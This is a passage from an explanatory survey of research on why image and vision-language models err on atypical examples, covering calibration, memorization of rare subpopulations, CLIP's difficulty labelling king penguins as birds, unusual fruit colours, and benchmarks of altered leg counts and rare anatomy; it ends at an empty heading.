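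| RoBERTa, sentence pairs | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. RoBERTa is a language model, used here to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy also fell as atypicality rose. Among predictions made with similar confidence, those on atypical inputs were wrong more often, so atypicality provides some information about errors beyond what confidence provides.

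The researchers also gave three text tasks to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023. These are its accuracies, in per cent, by quarter:

| Task | Most typical | Second | Third | Least typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article | 68.1 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| Positive or negative film review | 88.7 | 85.1 | 79.5 | 75.6 |
| Kind of answer a question calls for | 74.4 | 68.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 |

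Calibration was less regular. On the third task, for instance, the expected calibration error was 23.8 points in the third quarter and 20.7 in the last. Length may explain part of the fall in accuracy, since a long review has more room to mix praise with criticism.

A separate comparison used ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training pictures than others, while the test set has equally many of each. A network's accuracy fell from 71.6% on the most common fifth of the classes to 11.3% on the rarest, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 1.9 to 32.4 points. The network gave too much probability to the common classes. This comparison counts even a perfect specimen of a rare class as atypical, so it provides little evidence about poor examples within a class.

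### A theorem about overconfidence

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proved that overconfidence grows with atypicality in a simplified setting. There are two classes, and each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The probability that x belongs to the first class is

P(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·x))

where β is a list of true weights. The classifier uses a formula of exactly this form and estimates the weights from n training examples. Atypicality is half the squared distance of x from the origin. The theorem assumes that the true weights are small, which makes every input hard to classify, and that n is large, with d a small fixed fraction of it. If we then divide the inputs into equal groups by atypicality, the average overconfidence is larger in each successive group. It also grows faster when there is less training data.

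A classifier trained on a limited sample learns weights that are somewhat too large and point in slightly the wrong direction. It multiplies these weights by the input x, so they inflate its confidence more the farther x is from the origin.

In the theorem's setting, however, the classifier is right more often about atypical inputs, meaning those far from the origin. These inputs tend to lie farther from the decision boundary, where the correct class is less uncertain. The classifier's confidence rises faster than its accuracy, but its accuracy still rises, so the theorem does not explain the lower accuracy on atypical pictures and texts.

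### Adjusting the network's answers

A common way to reduce overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a network's log-probabilities by a number chosen on a separate set of labelled examples. A number above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which label comes first. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose this number separately for each group, the less typical groups needed larger ones. They therefore proposed a correction that depends on atypicality:

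log P_new(y | x) = φ(a(x)) × log P(y | x) + S_y + constant

The factor φ is a quadratic function of atypicality. When φ is small, the network's own output has less weight relative to the class scores S_y. With 1,000 classes, the method fits only 1,003 parameters.

For ResNet-152 on the least typical fifth of ImageNet pictures, ordinary temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error from 8.4 to 3.7 points, and the new method to 2.6. On the least typical fifth of CIFAR-100, the new method did no better than temperature scaling (10.9 against 10.5). The class scores can also change which class the model predicts. On ImageNet-LT, they raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 11.3% to 31.8% but lowered it on the most common ones from 71.6% to 62.7%.

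On the question task, Alpaca's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 69.6% on the least typical prompts and from 74.4% to 89.6% on the most typical. The method fitted only nine numbers for this task, which could hardly have taught the model what the questions mean, so Alpaca's original probabilities must already have contained enough information to correct many of its errors. Those errors evidently came partly from favouring some answers over others.

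The researchers also tried the method on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical photographs of skin conditions with labels for skin tone. Their network sorted the photographs into nine types of condition. With the new method, which did not use the skin-tone labels, accuracy was at least 69% in every skin-tone group. With ordinary temperature scaling, or with a separate temperature for each skin tone, it was no higher than 63% in any group. However, about 66% of the photographs show inflammatory conditions, so a program that always answered "inflammatory" would be about 66% accurate. Much of the gain may come from class scores that favour the common answer, so the gain is weak evidence that atypicality explained the errors.

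### Five measures of representation

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five ways to measure how well a data set represents an example:

- how much someone must alter the picture before the network changes its label
- how little the network's output for the picture changes after further training on other data
- how closely networks of different sizes agree about it
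- how confident those networks are on average
- how strong a privacy guarantee the training can satisfy while the network still labels the picture correctly

The last measure uses differential privacy, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds noise, so the finished network reveals almost nothing about whether any particular example was in the data. Such a network cannot memorize a rare picture and has to rely on features that many pictures share.

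The researchers applied the measures to handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The five rankings correlated strongly overall, especially those based on agreement and confidence, which come from the same networks. One exception was handwritten 1s, which the networks classified very confidently even though a small alteration was enough to change the label they assigned.

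Four hundred online workers picked either the best or the worst example from sets of nine pictures of the same class. Their choices correlated loosely with all five measures. About 25% of the digits they picked as worst were in the bottom tenth by the first measure, compared with 10% expected by chance. People seem to recognise a bad example more consistently than the best one. When 50 workers judged identical sets, 80% agreed on the worst picture but only 27% on the best, compared with 11% expected by chance.

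The measures disagreed about two kinds of unusual example. Some pictures scored well on confidence and agreement but poorly on the privacy measure and the measures related to the decision boundary. In Fashion-MNIST, these included "shirts" that looked like dresses or shorts, which the networks had apparently memorized as exceptions. Other pictures scored poorly only on the privacy measure. These included every handwritten 1 with serifs in the MNIST training set, a small but consistent group that a network can learn when trained without privacy limits.

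Carlini and colleagues then trained networks on only 5,000 pictures at a time, chosen by how hard they were to alter. On MNIST, the 5,000 least typical digits gave the best accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, a fairly typical group starting at the 60th percentile did best, with 77%. About a tenth of the 5,000 least typical pictures in the harder collections were exceptions of the kind just described, many of them misleading or mislabelled.

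Training on the least typical pictures began to give higher accuracy than training on the most typical once the training set exceeded about 10,000 pictures for Fashion-MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The choice of training pictures also affected which test pictures the networks got wrong. Networks trained only on typical pictures did very well on typical test pictures and lost accuracy almost entirely on atypical ones.

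### Why rare features take longer to learn

Training reduces a network's total error in small steps, so patterns shared by many examples dominate the early steps. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived exactly when a simple network, whose layers only multiply and add, learns each pattern. The network learns to list the properties of an item, such as a canary's ability to fly.

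A standard mathematical technique, singular value decomposition, splits the training data into separate dimensions, such as animal versus plant or bird versus fish. Each dimension has a strength s, which is larger when the dimension accounts for more of the items' properties. The time needed to learn it is roughly

t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small strength with which the dimension starts. If τ is 1 and ε is 0.01, a dimension of strength 4 takes 1.5 units of time, and one of strength 1 takes 4.6.

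Between learning one distinction and the next, the network can make errors that nothing in its training data supports. Once it has learned to tell animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it treats salmon rather like canaries and partly predicts that salmon can fly. The error goes away when the network learns the weaker dimension.

In this theory, an item's typicality is its position along a dimension, which equals a weighted sum of its properties. The weights form the prototype, which is an average of all the items' properties weighted by their typicality, so the training data determine typicality and the prototype together. The most typical birds are those farthest towards the bird end of the dimension, not those in the middle of the birds, so this definition can conflict with the density measure.

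The theory explains why a network learns weak patterns late, but the network learns all of them given enough time. The theory also covers only items that are already in the training data.

### Memorizing the long tail

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) considered new examples of rare kinds. He modeled each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed in foliage. A few subpopulations are common, and a "long tail" of others are rare.

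Suppose a training set of n examples contains only one from a certain subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all the data, more examples of it are likely to appear later, so memorizing the label helps. If it is far rarer, memorizing the label is nearly useless. One example isn't enough to determine which case applies. When subpopulations of the first kind add up to a large share of the data, a learner has to memorize examples of both kinds to come close to the best possible accuracy. These can include mislabelled examples, provided that labels are usually correct.

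Feldman defined how far a learner memorizes an example as

P(correct label | trained with the example) − P(correct label | trained without it)

If 95% of networks trained with an odd chair in their data label it correctly, and 20% of networks trained without it do, the score is 0.75.

To show how much memorization can matter, he considered 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with ten equally common classes and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. The lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that failed to fit these examples would have an error rate about seven points higher. The best possible learner makes errors only on subpopulations missing from its training data.

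This is a strong argument that errors should fall on items with low training typicality, and that such errors need not reveal a mistaken concept, since no learner could avoid them. But the model assumes that, for many subpopulations, the label cannot be inferred from the other examples. Someone who knows what makes an animal a bird can recognise an unfamiliar species, so the argument applies less well to categories with a reliable common feature. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds the conditions that rare subpopulations must make up a sizeable share of the data, perhaps 5 to 10%, and that the data must contain few wrong labels.

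Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on real pictures. They found that networks memorize a mixture of mislabelled pictures and correctly labelled unusual ones, and that removing these from the training data lowers accuracy noticeably. They also found many pairs of similar, rather unusual pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training picture made networks much less accurate on the test picture. Their data sets included MNIST, where Carlini and colleagues had found that removing single examples had no measurable effect. Such pairs may be so rare among MNIST's digits that researchers who test only some of the examples can miss them.

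### Predicting an example left out of training

A network that has memorized an odd chair labels it correctly and confidently, which hides how unusual the chair is. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) avoided this by testing each example only on networks trained without it. An example's consistency score is the share of those networks that label it correctly, averaged over training sets of different sizes.

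Calculating the scores directly for CIFAR-10 would have required training more than two trillion networks. The researchers instead trained 2,000 networks on random subsets of the data at each of nine subset sizes, and tested each network on all the pictures it had not trained on. Scores from four different network architectures had rank correlations above 0.91.

Some of the lowest-scoring pictures were mislabelled or ambiguous, and others showed objects in an unusual form, such as a fallen bottle or a burning forest. With more training data, networks sometimes did worse than chance on the ambiguous pictures, because the additional examples strengthened a pattern that pointed to the wrong label. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" after learning the regular past tense.

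Networks also learned high-scoring pictures sooner. The probability a network assigned to a picture's correct label, averaged over training, had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the picture's consistency score. Similarly, *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) found that examples a network resolves only in its later layers tend to have low consistency scores.

Density was a much poorer guide. When Jiang and colleagues measured it from the raw pixels, its rank correlation with the consistency score was between −0.10 and 0.15. Density in a trained network's feature space did better, and taking the labels into account generally helped. The best version raised a picture's score for nearby pictures with the same label and lowered it for those with other labels. An example in a crowded region can still be hard if its neighbours belong to another class.

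### The problem of circularity

A consistency score is an accuracy rate, so networks make more errors on low-scoring examples almost by definition. The score helps find difficult examples, but it does not show that they are difficult because they are atypical.

Other measures have the same problem to different degrees. A classifier's own confidence and a picture's distance from the decision boundary are computed from the same output that determines the errors. Agreement among other networks is more independent, but networks tend to fail on the same pictures, often because the label is wrong.

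A subtler problem arises when density is measured in the tested network's own feature space, because low density can be a symptom of the network's failure. Suppose a network relies on grass to recognise cows. It may place a picture of a cow on a beach far from its other cow pictures because it has failed to pick out the animal. A network with better features might place the same picture in the middle of them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring the correct label and by comparing predictions of similar confidence, but their densities still came from the networks they tested. In the text tasks, too, Alpaca supplied both the answers and the measure of atypicality.

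Ratings by people avoid the circularity. Counts taken directly from the training data, such as how many examples a class has or how often two objects appear together, also avoid it because they don't depend on the trained network. The results on ImageNet-LT use such counts. Density in raw pixels avoids the circularity too, but it is nearly useless for predicting difficulty.

When researchers remove one unusual picture from the training data and networks then fail on a similar one, the lack of training examples must be at least part of the reason. Researchers still rely on networks to find these pairs of pictures, but not to decide whether the removal had an effect.

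### Failure detection

Circularity matters less when the aim is to predict errors rather than explain them. Failure detection means accepting a classifier's answer if some score is high enough, and otherwise rejecting it or passing it to a person. Unlike calibration, it depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier whose confidence is 99% for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two separates every error from the correct answers.

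Liu, Cui and colleagues built typicality into training in *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024). They argued that networks become overconfident when training forces them to fit pictures whose labels describe them badly. In their example, a figure with a horse's head and a human body is labelled "horse", and a network gives that label 95% confidence when something near 50% would be more sensible. The figure is a borderline item, unlike a penguin, which a network should confidently label "bird".

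The method summarises each picture by the mean and variance of its features and compares them with those of up to 20,000 pictures that the network recently classified correctly. A picture therefore counts as typical if it resembles those the network already gets right, which makes the definition circular. Training then pushes the network to fit the labels of typical pictures more closely than those of atypical ones.

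The researchers judged each method by the error rate among the accepted answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this average was 7.3% with ordinary confidence and 6.5% with the new method. The network's overall accuracy hardly changed. Measuring typicality by density or by distance to the nearest neighbours gave no further improvement.

On CIFAR-100, the method lowered the average from 10.0% to 9.1% for one network. FMFP, an earlier method that aims at higher accuracy, reached 7.0%, and combining the two gave 7.3%. The combination did better than FMFP alone, with an average of 32.1% against 34.5%, when half of the test pictures were house numbers, which belong to none of the 100 categories and which the network should always reject. In this comparison, adding typicality to FMFP helped the network reject pictures from outside its categories but did not help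 it catch errors within them.

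## Penguins under the label "bird"

A model can have plenty of information about penguins and still fail to label them as birds. Its choice between "bird" and "fish" depends on how it connects a picture to those two words. In vision-language models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, this connection is simple and easy to inspect.

### Labelling by class name

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks whose embeddings share one feature space. It learned from pictures with captions. Training moved each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then sort pictures into any list of categories without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification:

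1. The text encoder turns each class name into an embedding, or vector. The standard procedure puts the name into 80 phrases, such as "a photo of a pear" and "a drawing of a pear", and averages the resulting vectors.
2. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector of the same length.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each class's vector. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
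4. The class with the highest similarity becomes the label.

To get probabilities, the model multiplies the similarities by 100 and applies the same formula that the networks tested by Lake and colleagues use. The factor of 100 matters because CLIP's similarities usually lie between about 0.1 and 0.3. With only two classes, similarities of 0.25 for "bird" and 0.23 for "fish" give a confidence of 88% in "bird".

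Each class thus has a single vector, which *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) calls a class prototype. A prototype in psychology is an average of the category's members, but this one comes from the category's name, so it depends on how people use that word in captions. Someone who posts a photograph of a penguin will probably write "penguin" rather than "bird".

### An example in two dimensions

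Suppose the vectors have only two numbers. The name "bird" is at (1, 0), "fish" at (0, 1) and "penguin" at (0.8, 0.6). All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates. Here are the similarities for two pictures:

| Picture | "bird" | "fish" | "penguin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, at (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Penguin, at (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

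If the only labels are "bird" and "fish", the model labels the penguin picture "fish", even though the picture is closer to "penguin" than to either of those labels. A program that also compared pictures with "penguin", and counted a match as a bird, would label both pictures correctly.

The program has to give the best match more weight than a simple average does. The penguin's average similarity to "bird" and "penguin" is (0.60 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.78, which is still below the 0.80 for "fish".

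### King penguins and Arctic foxes

*Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) reports failures of this kind in real models. With one vector per class, accuracy was 96% for birds overall but only 46% for king penguins. An overall figure can hide such a gap because, in a class of 20 equally common kinds, a 54% error rate on one kind adds only 2.7 points to the error rate of the class.

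In some of their other examples, the gap ranges from about 25 to 80 points:

| Group | Accuracy (%) | Comparison group | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic foxes | 52.0 | Typical foxes | 84.5 |
| Gibbons | 14.0 | Other apes | 93.5 |
| Pipe organs | 50.0 | All keyboard instruments | 75.5 |
| Puréed pears | 30.3 | Typical pears | 97.3 |

The researchers did not collect typicality ratings. They call a group atypical if it looks unlike the usual member of its class. Arctic foxes and gibbons also resemble a rival class, because Arctic foxes look rather like typical wolves and gibbons, which are small for apes, look like monkeys. Puréed pears are arguably a borderline item. Low accuracy doesn't always come from atypical members. The model labelled only 40% of screwdrivers "tool", but its accuracy for tools in general was even lower, at 31%.

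Moayeri and colleagues also compared all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that more diverse classes tended to have lower accuracy. They measured a class's diversity by the average squared distance of its pictures from their centre in feature space. The correlation was −0.28 when CLIP supplied both the features and the labels, and between −0.37 and −0.72 for the other combinations of three networks. Two of those networks were ordinary image networks with classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, so the pattern isn't limited to labelling by name. Such classifiers also have one list of weights per class.

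This correlation is only indirect evidence about atypical members, because it compares whole classes and does not identify which pictures the networks got wrong. Faulty labels could also produce it. For example, the "tiger cat" class, which mixes domestic cats and real tigers, would be diverse and hard to label correctly.

A separate experiment compared the effect of classifying by name with the effect of a type being rare in the training data. The researchers trained a classifier on CLIP's image features, using labelled foxes and varying the share of Arctic foxes. Classifying by the name "fox" worked about as badly for Arctic foxes as training on a set in which they made up 3% of the foxes.

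### Several vectors for each class

The method that Moayeri and colleagues propose gives each class hundreds of vectors. A language model, Vicuna, first lists ways in which members of the class can differ: kinds of pear, states such as "sliced", likely backgrounds, objects that often appear nearby, and general properties such as size and age. CLIP's text encoder turns each description into a vector. A class's score for a picture is the average of its k highest similarities:

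score = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest similarities)

The researchers used k = 16, so a penguin can score well as a bird even if it matches only a few of the descriptions. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74% on king penguins and from 96% to 97.6% on birds as a whole.

The researchers chose that example because the gain was large. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, over eight collections of pictures and two models, CLIP and BLIP-2:

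| Method | All pictures | Worst fifth of classes | Worst fifth of groups within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per class | 73.2 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Random words added to the name | 73.4 | 45.0 | 33.3 |
| Kinds of each class only | 74.1 | 46.0 | 34.8 |
| Many descriptions, k = 16 | 74.8 | 47.5 | 35.8 |

The improvement is modest, even for the worst groups. Random words hardly helped, so the content of the descriptions matters. An earlier method that adds only kinds, such as "king penguin" for "bird", had already achieved more than half of the gain in overall accuracy. On nine further collections, mostly with narrower classes, the new method raised CLIP's average accuracy from 60.7% to 62.6% and BLIP-2's from 53.3% to 53.9%, though BLIP-2 did slightly worse on pet breeds and aircraft models.

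A lower k helps unusual members more but creates new errors. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a picture of a fish lies at (0.5, 0.87). It scores 0.87 for "fish" and 0.50 for "bird", so the original rule labels it correctly. Its similarity to "penguin" is 0.92, so a rule that takes the best match mislabels it as a bird. When Moayeri and colleagues lowered k, accuracy on the worst classes kept rising, but overall accuracy rose at first and then declined.

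The method also depends on the accuracy of the language model's lists. Vicuna's lists included the gibbon under both ape and monkey. The monkey label is wrong and could reinforce the error the method is supposed to correct. The researchers found no false statements in a random sample of 300 answers, although 2.7% were uninformative. The method adds little computation, because the lists need to be made only once for each set of classes.

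### Recognising a penguin and calling it a bird

These gains came without retraining CLIP, so its embeddings already contained enough information to separate most king penguins from the other classes. The rule with one vector per class did not use that information. An error on a penguin is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned nothing about penguins.

However, the fact that penguins are birds came from Vicuna, not CLIP. Someone who could pick out penguins but had never heard that they were birds would make the same mistakes and benefit from the same list. The experiment shows that CLIP can recognise penguins, but not how well it connects them to the category "bird".

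That connection seems weak for many categories. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added 820 broader labels to ImageNet's 1,000 narrow ones, so that a picture of a leopard also counted as "feline" and "animal". They scored each broad label both by its own name and by the best match among the narrow classes it contains. They used mean average precision, which is 100 if every picture that belongs to a label ranks above every picture that doesn't.

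| Model | Broad label's own name | Best-matching narrow name |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller version | 24.9 | 58.7 |
| CLIP, larger version | 33.6 | 72.3 |
| OpenCLIP, largest version | 32.7 | 74.9 |
| UniCL, trained on ImageNet-21K | 38.2 | 41.2 |

The narrow names gave better results for 775 of the 820 broad labels. The gap between narrow and broad names was larger in larger models. UniCL had almost no gap when it was trained on ImageNet-21K, a bigger version of ImageNet whose labels include many broad categories. Xu and colleagues think the gap occurs because captions seldom use broad names. The less often a broad label's name appeared in captions compared with the names of its narrow classes, the larger its gap tended to be (correlation 0.43).

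Unfamiliar names can cause errors even on typical members, as may have happened with "tool", but they explain the penguin result less well because "bird" worked for nearly all the other birds. The penguins' unusual appearance is still the most likely reason for their low accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues likewise found that differences in subcategory were unusually common among ImageNet mistakes.

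CLIP often gives a picture the correct narrow label but the wrong broad one. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found many such cases, and on one collection CLIP got both labels right for only about half of the pictures. Some of these errors involve two different objects in the same photograph, so not all of them are failures to connect a kind with its category.

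Newer vision-language models that answer in words can also be inconsistent. According to *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026), they often name a species correctly and then give the wrong order, family or genus. On average, though, broad labels are easier for them. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that every model it compared, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, became less accurate as the labels became finer. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), the average accuracy of 18 models fell from 72.5% for an organism's phylum to 12.3% for its scientific name. Broad labels are easier to guess because there are fewer of them, so these averages don't rule out mistakes like the one on penguins.

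The question format also affects whether a model's information shows up in its answer. The 18 models could often pick an organism's common name from four options, but averaged only 3.9% when they had to produce the name themselves.

### Fruit in unusual colours

Sometimes one typical feature seems to outweigh the rest of the picture. Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested this with the colours of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable. They combined each name with nine colours to make 333 phrases, such as "green apple" and "purple lemon". They downloaded 20 pictures per phrase from the web and removed irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 6,050. CLIP labelled 81.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but only 51.3% of the new ones. It tended to confuse a yellow aubergine with other yellow things, such as lemons.

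Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point fall to colour, but the two sets differ in other ways. The new set includes drawings and artificially coloured objects, and came from a different search. As the tests on abnormal objects showed, networks usually do worse on a new collection even when its pictures are ordinary. The nine colours for each fruit also include its usual one, which would make the effect of unusual colours look smaller. It would be better to recolour the same photographs, or at least to compare normal and unusual colours within the new set.

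The researchers also tried describing each class by visual attributes they had selected using pictures. This raised accuracy to 85.6% on the ordinary pictures and 55.1% on the new ones, so the gap remained about 30 points.

Gare and colleagues also used an old model, a 2021 version of CLIP that labels 55.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly from the class names alone. *SigLIP 2* (2025) introduced a much stronger encoder of the same name, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports an accuracy of 83.1% for it and 82.3% for a version of DINOv3 with a text encoder. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the old CLIP reached 58.1% and SigLIP 2 reached 95.7%. Many of those pictures have unusual colours, so the fall on coloured fruit might well be smaller with a newer encoder.

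However, some newer encoders do worse than older ones on some colour tasks. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed the colour word in captions and checked whether a model still scored the true caption higher. One version of CLIP did so 83% of the time. SigLIP, from 2023, did so 48% of the time, which is about chance. SigLIP 2 did better than SigLIP but worse than CLIP.

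### How colours and objects become linked

An earlier experiment suggests how colour can mislead CLIP. Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, asked CLIP for the colour of a fruit or vegetable in a picture. CLIP was right 93% of the time when the object was alone. When a second fruit or vegetable was beside it, CLIP was right 1% of the time and gave the other object's colour 93% of the time, for example calling a lemon purple when it was next to an aubergine.

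Yamada and colleagues attribute this to the way CLIP matches a whole picture with a whole text. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour. Adding "purple" accounts for part of the aubergine as well, so "purple lemon" fits the picture better than "yellow lemon". When the objects had unnatural colours, the effect disappeared and CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random. The same matching could lead CLIP to label a yellow aubergine "lemon", because that word accounts for the colour and "aubergine" does not.

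The problem was much smaller in OFA, a model that learned only by generating text. It gave the right colour 86% of the time and the other object's colour 8% of the time. The mistake therefore depends on how a model learns to connect pictures with words, not only on how strongly a colour goes with an object.

Image encoders link objects to their usual colours, even when trained without captions. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, converted pictures of 708 kinds of object to grey. They trained a simple classifier to predict an object's usual colour from an encoder's features, then tested it on kinds of object it had not seen. With features from DINOv2, the classifier was right 42% of the time for the smallest version of the encoder and 48% for the largest, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common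 colour. When the researchers recoloured objects before turning them grey, the features still indicated the usual colour but not the new one. These results show that the features contain information about usual colours, but not that a model relies on it to name objects.

In some newer models, an unusual picture can override what the model has learned about an object's usual colour. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured photographs of 575 objects and showed them to three vision-language models that answer questions in words. Asked "What color is this strawberry?" about a blue one, for example, the models were right 82% to 84% of the time, nearly as often as with normal colours. But when the question was what colour most strawberries are, accuracy fell from 84–87% with a normal picture to 38–47% with a recoloured one. Both questions name the object,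 so they do not test whether the models would recognise a blue strawberry as a strawberry.

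## Five-legged animals and six-fingered hands

A picture of a dog with five legs still shows a dog. Researchers use such pictures to test whether a vision-language model reports what the picture shows or what is usual for that kind of thing. They change one typical feature, such as the number of legs, and ask the model about it directly. Most of the experiments with unusual colours and surroundings instead tested whether a model could still name or find the object.

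A model that miscounts a dog's legs gets a feature wrong, not the label, and might never mistake the dog for anything else. It may recognise the dog correctly and infer from this that it has four legs. A classifier that relies on typical features makes the opposite inference, from features to category. The tests are therefore more direct evidence about reliance on typical features than about category labelling. In the counting studies, "atypical" means only that a feature differs from its usual value, since nobody rated how typical the pictures looked.

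### An extra leg or stripe

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count the part that had changed. For the animals, they had a language model list 100 well-known species and an image generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, draw each one from the side and then add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also used image generators to alter car and shoe logos, and code to add or remove one element of a flag, a chess set or a game board.

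Two other sets of pictures were less familiar. One contained optical illusions, half of which had been changed so that the well-known answer was wrong. The other contained grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours, so the misleading expectation came from the picture itself.

The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The researchers tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. These are their average accuracies on the main test:

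| Pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Animals | 2 |
| Game boards | 2 |
| Logos | 6 |
| Flags | 9 |
| Patterned grids | 22 |
| Chess sets | 26 |
| Optical illusions | 51 |
| Average | 17 |

About 76% of the answers matched the usual count or the well-known answer. The average of 17% is somewhat inflated because the illusions had yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess correctly half the time, and half of the illusions were unaltered. Without the illusions, the average would be 11%.

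The researchers also asked the models yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on the original pictures and 25% on the altered ones. Guessing would score 50%, so the models were not just unsure. However, the correct answer was "yes" for every original picture and "no" for every altered one. A model with a general bias toward answering "yes" would show the same pattern, regardless of what it had learned about dogs.

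Removing the background raised counting accuracy from 17% to 38%. The researchers cut the animals and logos out of their surroundings and removed or greatly changed the backgrounds of the abstract pictures. The share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%, about twice as much as accuracy rose, so other wrong answers must have increased from about 7% to 27%.

Some of these pictures contain things that are hard for anyone to count. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. An altered Go board has around 19 lines in each direction, so a wrong count doesn't necessarily come from knowing the usual number.

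### Rare human anatomy

Image generators made many of those pictures, and a model in use is unlikely to be given a picture of a five-legged puma. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) used real medical images instead. Its test, AdversarialAnatomyBench, contains 100 images of atypical anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy, including X-rays, ultrasound scans and ordinary photographs. Atypical here means rare among people. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined, and about one in 10,000 has organs arranged as a mirror image of the usual layout.

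The 34 questions are simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the body the tip of the heart is on. For every atypical image, the correct answer differs from the one that is right for most people. A model that always gave the usual answer, regardless of the image, would do well on the typical half and fail on the atypical half.

Average accuracy across 25 models was 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones. GPT-5 did best on the atypical images, but its accuracy was still 36 points lower on them than on the typical ones. The table shows some of the results, in per cent:

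| Viewer | Typical images | Atypical images | Usual answer given on atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical students, average | 91.2 | 83.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 79.9 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 37.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1 | 26.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9 | 25.0 | 71.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model on typical images and one of the worst on atypical ones. A high score on ordinary scans is therefore weak evidence that a model examined them. Gemma 3 4B had a small gap between typical and atypical images mainly because it did badly on both.

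The students' accuracy fell by 8 points, so the atypical images may be a little harder in themselves, but that leaves most of GPT-5's 36-point gap unexplained. Image quality is unlikely to explain the rest, because Mayer and colleagues found that the two sets were of comparable quality, and the gaps remained when they deliberately degraded the images.

The researchers also offered "Unsure" as an answer, but leading models rarely chose it: they did so for 3.1% of the typical images and 2.5% of the atypical ones. A person who noticed something odd about a scan but couldn't interpret it would presumably choose "Unsure" more often for the atypical images.

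Asking models to look for oddities did not help much. When asked whether anything in an image was atypical, the models answered "yes" for most of the typical images as well as most of the atypical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at explaining its answers, but it named the relevant abnormality in only 34% of the atypical images it flagged. Some of the typical images may have contained other abnormalities, so a "yes" for one of them was not necessarily a false alarm.

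In a small additional test, the researchers asked which medical decision would be right for the patient. This time, three models did better on atypical anatomy than on typical anatomy. They tended to choose the more cautious option, which was correct for the atypical cases and wrong for the typical ones. Which images a model fails on can therefore depend on its default answer, which may not be the one that fits typical anatomy.

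### Rabbits with four ears

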